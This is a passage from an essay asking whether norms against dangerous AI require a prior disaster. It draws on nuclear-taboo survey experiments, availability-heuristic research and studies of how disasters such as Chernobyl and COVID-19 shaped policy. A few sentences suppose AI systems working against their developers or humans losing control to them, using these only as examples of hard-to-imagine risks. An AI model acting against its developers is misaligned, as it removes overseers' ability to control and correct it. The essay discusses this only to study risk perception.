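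This is the best experimental evidence that horror restrains people, but it also shows how little of that horror the respondents had retained. One respondent in the uninformed group chose the nuclear strike to spare people a lingering death from cruise missiles. General Groves had encouraged the belief that nuclear weapons kill gently when he told a Senate committee in November 1945 that radiation was a pleasant way to die. Everyone in the survey had presumably heard of Hiroshima, yet a short description of a nuclear strike's effects still halved approval. The restraint seems to come from picturing burns and radiation sickness, which a page of description can prompt even in people who have heard the city's name for decades without doing so.

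Respondents in that experiment heard from nobody who favoured the strike. Sagan and Valentino corrected for this in a 2025 study by presenting arguments both for and against nuclear use. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, a summary from CISAC, their research centre at Stanford, reports that counterarguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages. Legal and moral arguments had little effect. Only one argument remained effective, the warning that American use would set a precedent and encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

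Moral arguments had more effect in an earlier replication of the Iran study. Carpenter (2025), in *US public opinion could tie Trump's hands in war with Iran*, recalls that support for the strikes dropped dramatically when she and Alexander Montgomery slightly changed the question's format, especially if they first got people thinking about the ethics or legality of targeting civilians. The two findings are compatible if moral reminders work until somebody argues against them, as somebody would in a real crisis. The fear of precedent holds up better. It depends on people seeing that there is a line and expecting trouble once a government has crossed it, rather than on anyone remembering Hiroshima. This is close to Schelling's account of the taboo.

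### Whether the aversion is fading

If memory sustains the taboo, the taboo should weaken as the people who remember 1945 die. Slovic and Post (2026) write in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* that American restraint in Korea and Vietnam rested partly on "the visceral memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki", along with fear of escalation and concern for the country's reputation, and that these defences have since faded.

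In the autumn of 2024, they ran their own experiment, giving 2,957 Americans the Iran story and varying how many American soldiers would die if the ground war went on. About one respondent in seven chose a nuclear strike when no American deaths were mentioned, and more than a fifth did when the number was 100. When it was 40,000, half chose a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 35.9 percent chose one that would kill 2 million.

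The researchers then showed everyone both strikes together. Among people who had at first seen only the 2-million option, total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40 percent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. One participant called it "kind of like a bargain". This is stronger evidence against a public taboo than the raw levels of support, because a taboo should rule out both strikes however they compare. Still, about 70 percent of all choices were to continue the ground war.

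These results don't show that memory has faded, because Slovic and Post did not measure memory or compare one year with another. If the taboo were eroding, support for a strike should have risen since 2015, but a rough comparison suggests a drop, if anything. Half of their respondents chose the smaller strike to save 40,000 soldiers, whereas 56 percent of Sagan and Valentino's had done so to save 20,000. The drop may mean nothing, because the samples differ (Slovic and Post used a paid online panel, balanced by party).

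Age is a more direct test, and the results conflict. In the 2015 survey, older Americans were more willing to use nuclear weapons against Iran, although they had grown up closer in time to the bombing of Hiroshima. Battistelli and Farruggia found the reverse in Italy, where they surveyed 802 people in January 2025. Younger respondents were more likely to regard nuclear weapons as merely more powerful than other weapons and sometimes appropriate to use. Perhaps older Americans learned as children that the bomb had saved American soldiers, a lesson with less appeal in Italy.

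In the Italian survey, which asked about nuclear weapons without describing a war scenario, 81 percent of respondents said that using them is always wrong. Battistelli and Farruggia then asked this group for their reasons. Serious and lasting harm to innocent civilians was cited by 51 percent, retaliation or a bad precedent by 23 percent, and the environment by 8 percent. Only 18 percent, or about 15 percent of the whole sample, said that nuclear use was immoral in itself or illegal. If a taboo is strictly defined as a rule people obey without weighing consequences, few Italians hold one. But one would expect people with the victims of Hiroshima in mind to cite harm to civilians, so the survey gives the premise some support.

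Russia is a different kind of test because its leaders have talked about nuclear use for years. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* summarises a 2025 study by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco, who surveyed a representative sample of Russians after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Approval of nuclear strikes on NATO countries had not changed significantly since before the invasion. Smetana and Onderco suggest that official threats had made such strikes seem more normal while the war had made people more afraid of NATO's retaliation, and that the two effects cancelled out. If so, Russian opinion stayed steady at least partly because people feared what might happen to Russia.

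### Weapons without a Hiroshima

If aversion to a weapon comes from a remembered catastrophe, people should object less to weapons that have no famous catastrophe associated with them. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,046 American adults each rated their approval of twenty hypothetical strikes on a scale from 1 to 5. Each strike targeted a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a war over the East China Sea. The researchers randomly varied the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount") to isolate the effect of the weapon.

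| Weapon | Change in approval compared with a conventional weapon | Best-known use |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | +0.06 (not statistically significant) | No famous lethal attack |
| Cluster munitions | −0.24 | Many wars, no single famous attack |
| Chemical | −0.73 | Gas in the First World War |
| Biological | −0.76 | No famous use in war |
| Nuclear | −0.91 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

Americans rejected biological weapons slightly more than chemical ones and almost as strongly as nuclear ones, though the small gap between biological and nuclear weapons is statistically significant. Making a strike nuclear lowered approval more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount", which lowered it by 0.57. When a nuclear strike was likely to succeed and the alternative had only moderate odds, respondents chose the alternative 76 percent of the time. That is a much stronger aversion to nuclear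 weapons than Press, Sagan and Valentino found. Allison and colleagues think this may be because their respondents had several other weapons to choose from and faced enemies that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

But fear of a counterattack does not explain the ranking. Respondents thought a biological strike was slightly more likely than a nuclear one to provoke a counterattack, and that cluster munitions were the most likely to do so, yet they were fairly relaxed about cluster munitions. Allison and colleagues attribute the pattern to how horrific and indiscriminate people consider each type of weapon.

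Researchers have not settled whether people object more to nuclear or chemical weapons. In *The lesser evil?*, Smetana and colleagues (2023) found that Americans objected more to chemical weapons, possibly because they associate gas with rogue states. If that is right, it further weakens the premise that the taboo depends on remembered horror, since the weapon with the most famous catastrophe would not be the one people object to most.

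Defenders of the premise have two replies about biological weapons. One is that people remember the horror of disease. Allison and colleagues wonder whether the coronavirus pandemic affected the answers. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the premise considerably, because it means that people can transfer their dread of natural events to a weapon that has never caused a famous disaster. The other reply is that the stigma of biological weapons comes from nuclear ones, because both are "weapons of mass destruction". Some of it probably does, but Vannevar Bush had mainly biological weapons in mind when he drafted that phrase, within months of Hiroshima, so the stigma can hardly come entirely from nuclear weapons.

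Cyber weapons complicate the conclusion that catastrophes do not matter. They also have no famous disaster, yet Americans show no aversion to them. Allison and colleagues think people regard them as bloodless, and suggest that lethal attacks might change this. People can therefore feel strong aversion or none to a weapon with no famous disaster, and their reaction seems to depend on whether they can already imagine what the weapon does to a body. Allison and colleagues did not ask about autonomous weapons, which they leave to future research.

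### A taboo among leaders

Tannenwald's history of the taboo is mostly about presidents, diplomats and officials, and her defenders can fairly say that a public opinion poll tests something else. In a quotation in Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, she says the most important restraint on using nuclear weapons is "the fact that we think of them as different from conventional ..." Inside a government, that belief restrains people early, when planners decide which options to prepare and advisers decide which to mention. The experiments start after that early restraint has failed. In the Libyan story, respondents read a headline reporting that the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a nuclear strike would double the chance of success. They then had to say whether they would go along with a proposal that the Joint Chiefs would be reluctant to make if the taboo is strong.

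Sagan and Valentino answer that a taboo would have to hold under these conditions. They add that a real war would anger people more than a mock news story, so their figures probably understate support for nuclear use. They may well be right about the public, but their experiments cannot show how hard it is for a president or a general to propose nuclear use.

Two surveys offer some evidence about the people who would have to carry out the order. In 2024 Carpenter's team at the University of Massachusetts asked Americans with military training whether they would obey an order to launch a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. About half said they would, and over a third said they would refuse. Most of the 15 percent who answered in their own words said they would disobey, demand answers, desert or resign. When Carpenter repeated the question in June 2025, the share who would obey had fallen by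 5 percentage points. However, respondents risk nothing by promising disobedience in a survey, and a launch would not need everyone's cooperation.

Public opinion can also influence leaders. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which polling data changed politicians' views on international questions, and others in which public preferences affected policymakers' willingness to support nuclear use. Nixon and Kissinger held back from using nuclear weapons partly because they expected public outrage. A president who had read the Iran study might expect less outrage.

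### What is left of the first premise

The defenders' reply supports the taboo but somewhat weakens the premise that it depends on remembered horror. If restraint lies in rules about custody, in doctrine, and in what officers learn about the laws of war, then it can outlast anyone's memory of 1945. Later members of an institution can follow its rules without sharing the horror that may have led others to create them.

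The experiments cannot settle whether the taboo needed Hiroshima to begin, but they undermine the stronger claim that remembering Hiroshima sustains it. Detailed knowledge of what the bomb did to people does strengthen restraint, but people have to be continually reminded of it, and other motives, such as fear of precedent, seem to withstand counterarguments better. This should also lower expectations of how much an AI disaster would strengthen norms against dangerous AI. Seventy years after Hiroshima, a majority of Americans in a survey were willing to repeat such a bombing to save 20,000 soldiers.

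## The availability heuristic and dangers nobody has seen

The argument's second premise is that people judge dangers using the availability heuristic, which means they judge how likely or common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody can recall an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, so on this view the danger will seem remote to most people, however good the arguments that it is real, and they will see no need for a norm. This follows only if recall matters as much as the premise claims and only real events can supply the examples.

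### Famous names and the letter K

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named the shortcut in *Availability*. In one of their ten studies, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some heard the names of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard those of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. One group then wrote down all the names they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. A second group judged whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people had judged by how easily they could recall names of each sex.

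The shortcut usually works, because common things tend to be easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something besides frequency makes examples easy to recall. In another study, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because words are easier to recall by their first letter. In a variant of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

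### Whether the feeling of ease matters

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) pointed out in *Ease of Retrieval as Information* that the study of famous names is ambiguous. The listeners may have noticed that famous names came easily, or they may just have recalled more of them. In the second case, the heuristic is close to trivial, since people always judge by what comes to mind.

Schwarz and colleagues ran an experiment with 40 women at a German university to separate the two. About half of the women described times they had behaved assertively, and the rest described times they had behaved unassertively. In each group, some had to find six examples, which was easy, and others twelve, which was hard. The women then rated their own assertiveness on a ten-point scale. Those who had found six examples of assertive behaviour averaged 6.3, and those who had found twelve averaged 5.2, although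 they had twice as much evidence of being assertive. The pattern reversed among the women who described unassertive behaviour. A second experiment with 158 students gave similar but smaller differences. In a third, which Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) summarise, participants could blame the difficulty on distracting music, and those who found twelve examples of assertive behaviour felt more assertive than those who found six.

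If this is right, asking people to think hard about AI disasters could backfire. Someone who struggles to think of a fifth way AI could cause a catastrophe might end up less worried than someone who stopped at two.

But the effect has not held up well. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, which shrank by up to a third when they allowed for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful experiments and not failed ones. The feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalysed their data with more weight on large studies, and the average effect fell to practically zero. It also reports that the assertiveness experiment failed to replicate in a representative sample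 of 1,323 Americans. In 2021 Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated the experiment with 661 people and found no evidence that the number of examples affected how assertive people thought they were.

The large replications deserve more trust than the pooled average. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes a comparison of 15 psychology topics that each had a meta-analysis and a large replication whose methods the researchers had fixed in advance. It reports that the meta-analysis gave a significantly larger effect for 12 of the 15, and that the pooled estimates were on average nearly three times as large as the replication estimates.

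There may be exceptions. Replication Index describes a few experiments as more convincing, including some in which people judged how expensive a shop was, and suggests that ease of recall could matter where people have no settled opinion. Most people know much less about the odds of an AI catastrophe than about their own assertiveness, so ease of recall might still affect how likely they think a catastrophe is, though nobody has shown that it does.

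### Judging causes of death

The examples people remember can distort their judgement even if the feeling of ease in recalling them has no effect. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) provides the classic evidence on real dangers. In one experiment, 74 people were told the yearly US death toll from either road accidents (50,000) or electrocution (1,000), and then estimated the toll from 40 other causes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which killed 15 times as many. They also thought floods killed more people than asthma, which killed nine times as many as floods. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage was a cause of such errors. The local paper had reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death.

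The premise does not fit well with one pattern in their data, which is that people generally overestimated rare causes of death, including some they had probably come across few, if any, examples of. Botulism killed about two Americans a year, but the typical estimate was 379 in one group and 88 in the other. Smallpox killed nobody, but the estimates were 88 and 37. Part of the overestimation arises because nobody can guess fewer than zero deaths. Still, when a list named a danger, people did not dismiss it for lack of a recent case.

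In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) compared Lichtenstein's original data with two later studies, one in Germany and one in Switzerland. In all three, the media gave dramatic deaths far more coverage than their numbers warranted, but only Lichtenstein's participants overestimated dramatic deaths relative to undramatic ones. The combined data favoured the hypothesis of no such difference by about seven to one. People's estimates followed the deaths they knew of among family, friends and acquaintances much more closely than those they had heard about in the media. Pachur concludes that people are more selective about which examples they use than Tversky and Kahneman supposed, and discount those they have reason to think unrepresentative.

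The two later studies were small, with 45 and 85 participants, and Pachur notes that the media may still affect how worried people are, as opposed to how many deaths they estimate. If the finding holds, it weakens the case for expecting a disaster to change minds around the world. Nearly everyone would learn of an AI disaster in another country from the news, the kind of example Pachur's participants seem to have discounted.

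### What forty quiet years teach

Research on decisions from experience gives the premise better support. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev had students choose between gambles. Half read the odds, while the other half had two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid. One choice was between losing 3 for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The certain loss was the choice of 64 percent of those who read the odds, compared with 28 percent of those who learned by pressing buttons.

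Most of the button-pressers stopped after about 15 tries in all. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48 percent chance (0.9 to the power 7) of never seeing the loss, and anyone who never sees it will naturally think the button safe. Weber applied this to climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She argued that few people had suffered from global warming themselves, and that statistics did not alarm them the way that suffering from it would have.

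The same calculation works for disasters. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of getting through one year without it is 0.99, so the chance of getting through 40 is 0.99 to the power 40, or about 0.67. About 67 percent of people with 40 years of experience have therefore never seen one. If people go by experience alone, this group will think the danger negligible, while the other third, who have seen at least one in 40 years, will think it at least two and a half times as common as it is.

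Floods fit this picture because they strike different places in different years, so people who have seen one can warn the rest. A worldwide disaster either affects everyone or doesn't happen. At the same odds, there is a 67 percent chance that 40 years pass without one, and then nobody can warn others from experience. If the disaster would kill everyone, anyone alive to check the record will find no past case, however high the odds were.

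Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008) that people may well underestimate the chance of human extinction because it has never happened. He also worried that a society used to small hazards would treat them as the worst that could happen. The idea came from research on flood plains by the geographer Robert Kates. In a passage quoted by Tversky and Kahneman, Kates described people as "very much prisoners of their experience". They thought they didn't need to plan for a flood larger than the largest they had seen recently. Similarly, someone who has only seen AI go wrong through scams and false answers might treat those as the worst it could do.

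Even people who have lived through a disaster do not stay frightened for long. The economist Justin Gallagher studied flood insurance across the United States in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014). In the year after a large flood, the number of policies in the flooded communities rose by roughly 9 percent. It then fell steadily to its old level within a decade, although the risk of flooding had not changed. If the memory of Hiroshima had faded at that rate, it would have been gone before the nuclear taboo prevailed, some fifteen years after the bombing. Something had to keep renewing it, and the fallout scares and campaigns of the 1950s are obvious candidates.

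Both studies also contain evidence against the argument. Gallagher found that people in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one also bought more insurance, at about a third of the rate in flooded communities. They had seen the flood only on the news. In the button experiment, most of the students who had only read about a possible loss gave up money to avoid it. People neglect rare dangers when they have only experience to go on. A description can make up for a lack of experience, at least when the odds are known and undisputed, but people fiercely dispute the odds of an AI catastrophe.

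### Dangers people can only imagine

Tversky and Kahneman defined availability to include how easily people can construct examples, as well as how easily they can retrieve them. Their original theory therefore gives little basis for concluding that only real events count because recall matters. At the end of their paper they discussed events so unusual that the past seems unhelpful for judging them. They had no experiment on this, but suggested that people try to make up a story leading from the present to the event, and judge the event's likelihood by how plausible the story is. "If no reasonable scenario comes to mind, the event is deemed impossible" or very unlikely. If one story is especially compelling, the event seems probable. Their example was a film about an accident that sets off a nuclear war.

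John Carroll tested the idea in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some people to imagine that Gerald Ford had won and others to imagine that Jimmy Carter had. Each group then thought the result they had imagined was more likely, even though nobody had a memory of either victory.

Trying to imagine a danger can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. They described symptoms that were easy to picture to some students, such as headaches and aching muscles, and symptoms that were hard to picture to others, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Students who imagined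 the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease. Those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought it less likely than students who had not tried to imagine anything.

Both experiments are of the same kind and period as the assertiveness study, so their results should be treated with some caution. If their results hold, people should worry much more about some AI dangers than others. Most people can picture a drone that hunts down a man in the street. It is much harder to picture humans losing control to systems that think faster than they do, through a series of steps that nobody can specify in advance. Asking people to imagine this might leave them less worried than before. Tversky and Kahneman noticed a related problem in chess, where players think of their own moves more easily than their opponent's and so tend to underestimate the opponent's initiative. Anyone trying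 to imagine an AI system that works against its developers would be prone to the same mistake.

Talk can also make a danger easy to recall. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe a process they call an availability cascade. Someone voices alarm about a danger, and others who know little about it take the alarm as evidence and repeat it. People with doubts keep quiet because they do not want to look callous or ignorant. Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall, which makes it seem more likely and leads to more repetition. Kuran and Sunstein call the activists, journalists and politicians who try to start a cascade availability entrepreneurs.

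One of their cases is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 a television report and an environmental group warned that it could give children cancer. The evidence came from laboratory animals, and nobody could point to a child it had harmed. Parents stopped buying apples, and the manufacturer took Alar off the market for food crops within months. Kuran and Sunstein tell this as a cautionary tale, because they thought cascades often produced wasteful regulation and wanted to shield officials from them. But it is a clear case of people acting against a danger none of them had seen. They gave up very little, though, since there were other apples and other fruit. Giving up a technology worth trillions of dollars would be harder, and the companies that sell it can start cascades of reassurance.

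In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also warns that people can overestimate a danger. Adding details to a story makes it sound more plausible but less probable, because every detail has to come true. The psychological research therefore doesn't show whether people fear AI too much or too little, but it is evidence against the idea that they can fear it only after a disaster.

### What people feared by the middle of 2026

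By mid-July 2026 no AI system had caused a catastrophe, but most Americans were worried about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 80 percent of 1,397 adults surveyed in March were very or somewhat concerned about it. Fifty-five percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent a year earlier. People elsewhere were less pessimistic. In a 2025 survey of 30 countries, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises, 52 percent said AI products made them nervous, but 59 percent thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

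If people needed a disaster before they could worry, these numbers should be much lower. Someone who believes a disaster is necessary can reply that this worry is about something other than catastrophe. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of people's concerns. Its two surveys, in February and March and from mid-June to 19 July, asked Americans what effect they expected AI to have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. They were most pessimistic about privacy, where 69 percent expected harm, followed by children's safety online (61 percent) and jobs (58 percent). Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm.

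People can easily recall examples of all three leading worries, which is roughly what the availability heuristic would predict. Most have had a letter or an email about stolen data, many parents have seen social media affect their children, and nearly everyone has heard of a factory that replaced its workers with machines. However, catastrophe was not among the survey's 13 areas, so we can't tell where people would have ranked it.

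People also worry about AI's effect on jobs without having experienced it themselves. In Quinnipiac's survey, 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year before. Most of them had not lost a job to AI and did not expect to, since only 30 percent of those in work were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete.

People who use AI more seem to worry about it less. Annenberg found that 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month thought its effect on the country would be negative, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. Heavy users may be like the students with the buttons, who tried the risky one a few times and saw nothing go wrong, or people who dislike AI may simply avoid it. But people who say they know more about AI worry more. Half of those who told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal about it were very concerned, compared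 with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything.

The sharpest change in Annenberg's surveys concerned data centres, which people can see. Opposition to building one in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, while expectations of AI's effect on the country barely moved. When Quinnipiac gave opponents a list of three possible reasons, 72 percent chose electricity costs and 64 percent chose water use, neither of which has much to do with superintelligence.

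Two other results bear more directly on norms against dangerous AI. Quinnipiac's respondents opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, 51 to 36 percent. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults in June, found that 89 percent wanted independent reviewers to examine the most powerful systems before companies deploy them, and 80 percent wanted the federal government to have the power to block a system found to pose a risk. The question about blocking systems did not specify what kind of risk, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. Their views were probably not very firm either, since 56 percent said they did not know enough to say whether they trusted the government or the company Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe. Even so, a large majority supported strict rules on AI without a catastrophe to remember, so the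 public's lack of examples would be a weak explanation if governments still fail to act.

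## Focusing events and what a disaster does to policy

Governments often ignore what most voters tell pollsters they want, so the surveys on AI do not show what governments will do. The argument's third premise is that policy and norms change only when a disaster supplies an example. People who talk of an AI Chernobyl often also assume that such a disaster would be enough to change them. Political scientists have studied how disasters affect policy for four decades, mostly in the United States. They usually count laws, hearings and news stories, which are easier to observe than norms. Their findings are therefore better evidence about whether governments would legislate after an AI disaster than about whether people would come to think that building a certain kind of AI system is wrong.

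### How a policy window opens

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy to find out why some problems suddenly get the government's attention. In a 1984 book he described three mostly separate streams. The first is problems competing for attention, the second is policies that experts and lobbyists have already worked out, and the third is politics, meaning the public mood, the parties in power and the demands of interest groups. A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. Someone still has to connect them, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. Many of them have had a solution for years and are looking for a problem to attach it to.

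A window can open because a statistic such as the unemployment rate gets worse. It can also open because of a focusing event. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote Kingdon's remark that disasters can "simply bowl over everything standing in the way of prominence". Kingdon used the term loosely, and included symbols that catch on and the personal experiences of politicians. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, narrowed it to events that meet five conditions:

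1. The event is sudden, so officials can say that nobody saw it coming and defenders of the existing policy have little time to prepare.
2. It is relatively rare. People get used to frequent events.
3. It does harm, or shows that greater harm is possible.
4. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or group of people.
5. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, which makes it hard for officials to deal with it quietly.

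Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can predict how much attention one will get. An accident inside an AI company could easily fail the fifth condition, since the company would know first and could choose how to describe it.

Kingdon also thought that a focusing event needs "accompaniments", such as an existing worry or a second event soon after the first. In his interviews with transport experts, every mention of air crashes came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago a few months later. A second event helps because one disaster can look like a fluke. DeLeo and colleagues cite research on floods in which single events tended not to open policy windows and policy changed as experience accumulated. It would therefore be unusual for a single AI disaster to change policy.

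### Four kinds of disaster

Birkland compared what happened in American politics after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The outcome depended a good deal on who already had a proposal ready. After large earthquakes, seismologists and engineers urged Congress to support research and sturdier buildings. No comparable group of experts pressed for prevention after hurricanes, so Congress talked mostly about relief.

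After the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spills by passing the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Birkland (2019) reports in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that environmental groups testified more often than before and mentioned spills by name, while oil companies testified less and spoke of spills in general. The companies had reason to avoid the subject, because television was showing oil-covered birds in what viewers thought of as a pristine wilderness. In an industrial harbour, the same spill might have seemed like more damage to an already damaged environment.

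On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, lost its cooling and part of its fuel melted. The accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. The nuclear industry was much keener to testify than the oil companies would be ten years later, because it could describe the accident as a success for the backup systems. Opponents of nuclear power drew the opposite conclusion. People had taken sides well before 1979, and an accident with no visible victims gave neither side much reason to change its position.

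Birkland cites research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones that dates the decline of nuclear plant building in America to the early 1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for it. By 1974 a regulator was replacing the agency that had promoted nuclear power, and the industry's prospects were already poor. The accident at most sped up a retreat that had other causes, including cost. Birkland now thinks this is typical, and that a focusing event can break a deadlock or accelerate a trend but does not create a policy by itself.

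### What gets the blame

Birkland assumed when he wrote *After Disaster* that an event would make the causes of a problem clearer and narrow the debate. In his 2019 paper he calls that view incomplete at best, partly because of the Columbine school shooting and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

After two students killed thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parents and much else. Congress has little power over parents or entertainment, and the gun lobby was too strong for it to do much about guns, so it settled on harsher penalties and money for school security. Supporters of the existing gun laws argued that it was wrong to exploit a tragedy and unwise to legislate in haste. They only had to wait for attention to move on, which it did. AI companies could make the same arguments after an AI disaster, and they would sometimes have a point.

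The hijackers of September 2001 took box cutters through airport checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that did not lock. Congress dealt with both weaknesses. It also passed the Patriot Act within weeks, and conservatives had wanted many of that law's provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks reported in 2004, when the new law and a new Department of Homeland Security were already in place. The government thus chose most of its response from existing proposals, before it had finished finding out what went wrong.

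### Chernobyl, Fukushima and COVID-19

People who expect an AI disaster cite Chernobyl most often, and it did lead to treaties quickly. A reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant noticed the fallout, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only under pressure. By the end of September, governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on helping countries respond to them.

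Several things made this possible. The fallout had crossed many borders, and nobody could dispute where it came from. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had people who could draft a treaty and had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects before the accident. Three Mile Island had produced no treaty, because it harmed no other country. But it led the American nuclear industry to set up an institute whose inspectors visit every plant, and after Chernobyl the world's nuclear operators founded an association on the same model.

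The Chernobyl conventions oblige governments to report accidents and cooperate on assistance, but not to build fewer reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and their government closed the country's plants, while France kept building reactors. If the disaster described by the unnamed executive in Russell's story happened, and governments reacted as they did in 1986, AI companies might have to report serious incidents but face no limit on what they could build.

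In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. The accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. They already had the conventions of 1986, and the worst contamination was in Japan. At home, Germany decided within months to close all its reactors by 2022, while Britain and the United States kept theirs. All three countries saw the same accident, so the difference must lie in conditions that existed before it. Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement and had first legislated a phase-out in 2002.

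COVID-19 is the hardest case for anyone who thinks a disaster would be sufficient. DeLeo and colleagues found that it only partly met Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was rare and certainly harmful, but it took weeks to reach most countries, it was not confined to any place or group, and American health officials knew of it at least a week before the public. It still got more attention in Congress and in the *New York Times* than any other outbreak since 1995 that they examined. By the autumn of 2020 Congress had passed eleven laws in response, one of them worth $2 trillion. All eleven dealt with the pandemic's effects, and none was meant to prevent another pandemic.

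DeLeo and colleagues thought that reform would probably come once the emergency was over, and some did. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, and World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. The agreement has no means of enforcement, and the United States stayed out.

Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Scientists still dispute whether a leak caused the pandemic. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even a remote chance that one did should have been enough to ban the riskiest research, which few laboratories do and which they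 think has produced little of value. In August 2025 this research was still largely unrestricted around the world, although the American government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that a ban had become harder to get because the issue had become partisan.

A disaster can also leave a government less able to act. *Defocusing Disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) models how climate disasters affect efforts to cut emissions. In the model, a disaster makes the danger more salient, so cutting emissions looks more worthwhile, but it also destroys output and forces the government to spend on rebuilding. If the second effect is larger, a government can do less to cut emissions even though it is more worried.

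Disasters may now draw less public attention than they used to. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compares Google searches about 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Searches were significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it. The paper attributes this to the amount of information and misinformation that came with the pandemic, and to political polarisation. Six storms per period is a small sample, and people may have switched from Google to other ways of following storms. But if the paper's explanation is right, an AI disaster in the late 2020s would get less attention than an equally bad one would have got in 2015.

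### Acting on a measurement

The evidence so far shows that a disaster is not sufficient. The ozone layer is a near-perfect counterexample to the claim that a disaster is necessary.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Four years later the United States banned most spray cans that used them, but manufacturers fought further limits into the 1980s. In May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had dropped steeply since the 1970s. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve production of the main CFCs, researchers had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss, and nobody could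 name a person it had killed.

As with Chernobyl, much of the work was already done when the British scientists published. The UN's environment programme had been running negotiations for years, and countries had signed a framework treaty two months earlier. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had worked on substitutes and supported international limits in 1986. George Shultz, Secretary of State in an administration that generally disliked regulation, found the science persuasive and pushed for a strong agreement. The negotiators wrote the agreement so that members could tighten it later and had to restrict trade with countries that didn't join.

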